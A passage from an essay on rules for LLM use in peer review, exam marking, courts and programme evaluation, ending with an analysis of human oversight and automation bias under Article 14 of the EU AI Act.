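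None of these measures gives reviewers more time. Respondents who suggested how conferences could help mentioned the workload most often. ICML's reviewers wrote an average of about 5.2 reviews each, and each paper received about 3.8. To reduce the load to four reviews per person, the conference would have to recruit 31% more reviewers, give each paper 2.9 reviews, or reject about 24% of papers before review. Each option has drawbacks. New reviewers may know less about the subject and rely more on an LLM, and fewer reviews per paper would make decisions less consistent.

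Nobody seems to have tested whether a smaller workload reduces prohibited use. The evidence comes mainly from people explaining why they broke a rule, and it is more comfortable to blame workload than lack of effort. But Ines can't properly check 12 reports a day under any rule, so a rule that reserves judgement for people has to leave them enough time to judge. Respondents also wanted reviewers to be better matched to subjects, because a reviewer who knows the subject needs an LLM less.

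### Rules in other professions

Research funders share medical journals' concern about confidentiality. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health, a large public funder of medical research, prohibited its grant reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques.

Exam regulators have concentrated on keeping a person involved. In England, AI may not be the sole marker of a learner's work, according to the title of Gateway Qualifications' notice. This prevents an awarding body from removing its markers altogether. But requiring a person is a weak protection if that person can work like Karl, who would put his name to the AI's mark without forming his own judgement. The requirement is more useful if the person has to mark the script before seeing the AI's mark.

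American courts have mostly relied on judges' existing duties, and the federal interim guidance only suggests that users consider disclosure. The most interesting rule comes from Judge Wingate's office, where staff now attach a printed copy of every case a draft cites. The rule applies to all drafts, so nobody has to find out whether an LLM wrote one, and the judge can see immediately whether staff have complied. But it wouldn't reveal a relevant case that the draft omitted.

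Other employers could copy the idea by asking for something that normally only a person who has done the work would have. A consultancy could require evaluators to submit two things with each report: a provisional verdict dated before the LLM produced its draft, and a note of how many people the figures leave out. Evaluators could fake both with an LLM, so this works best where somebody occasionally questions them about what they submitted.

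Programme evaluators started discussing professional rules within a few months of ChatGPT's release. When Kates and Wilson (2023) wrote *AI for Evaluators*, they could find no article in the field's journals that dealt directly with AI in evaluation. They thought it was too late to resist the technology and urged evaluators to use what agency they had to shape it. In their view, evaluators must tell the people they work for how they use AI and "where our human expertise is harnessed". They also suggested that the American Evaluation Association consider adding ethical AI use to its guiding principles and list of competencies.

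The request to say where human expertise was used is better than a bare disclosure rule because it would distinguish Ruth from Karl. But Kates and Wilson were more relaxed than ICML about what an LLM could do. They had ChatGPT suggest criteria for evaluating a homeless shelter and called the results "a stunningly good set of starting points". Criteria determine what counts as success. If an LLM proposes judging the training programme by the employment rate of those who finish, and the evaluator agrees, the evaluation excludes the dropouts before anyone collects data.

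Kates and Wilson expected evaluators to review and finalise the AI's proposals. An evaluator could also show the proposed criteria to the funder and the trainees and ask what was missing, which might produce better criteria than the evaluator would have thought of alone. Kates and Wilson saw a danger in letting AI replace such conversations, because organisations gain from taking part in an evaluation as well as from reading the report. A rule for programme evaluation might therefore do more good by protecting the discussion of criteria than by restricting who writes the text.

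### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, turns some of these ideas into law. It applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and most of its duties fall on the companies that supply them.

The Act's list of high-risk uses, as adopted in 2024, includes systems that evaluate what students have learned and systems that help judges research and interpret facts and the law. It does not include peer review or programme evaluation. The 2024 text also exempts some systems that only improve work a person has already completed, unless they pose a significant risk. This exemption is similar to ICML's distinction between polishing and judging.

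Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, which can include medical devices.

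The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires a supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The supplier must enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations for decisions that people make. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe this in the subtitle of *Automation Bias in the AI Act* as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight.

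Laws rarely name a psychological bias, but this one does, and it at least recognises that having a person present isn't enough. But awareness seems to be a weak remedy. Warnings didn't protect people from Williams-Ceci's biased writing assistant, and a 20-hour course on AI didn't stop errors planted in ChatGPT's output from misleading doctors. A supplier that put a notice about automation bias on every screen might satisfy this part of the law without changing any marks. The law does require more than notices, and a regulator could reasonably argue that people can't oversee a system effectively if its design leads them to approve everything.

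The 2026 amendment also weakened the Act's separate duty on training. Companies that supply or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. This may matter less than it seems, because general training has helped little in experiments.

Article 14 is most specific about systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Unlike the rest of the article, which mainly covers what the system must let people do, this rule requires them to act. Separate checks matter a great deal because two people who check the same AI output may still miss the same error.

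If an exam board in the EU buys an AI marking system in 2028, Article 14 will require that the examiner be able to see what the system can't do well and to change any mark. The article does not specify how many scripts an hour the examiner may have to approve, or whether the examiner should read the script before seeing the mark, so the exam board will have to decide both.
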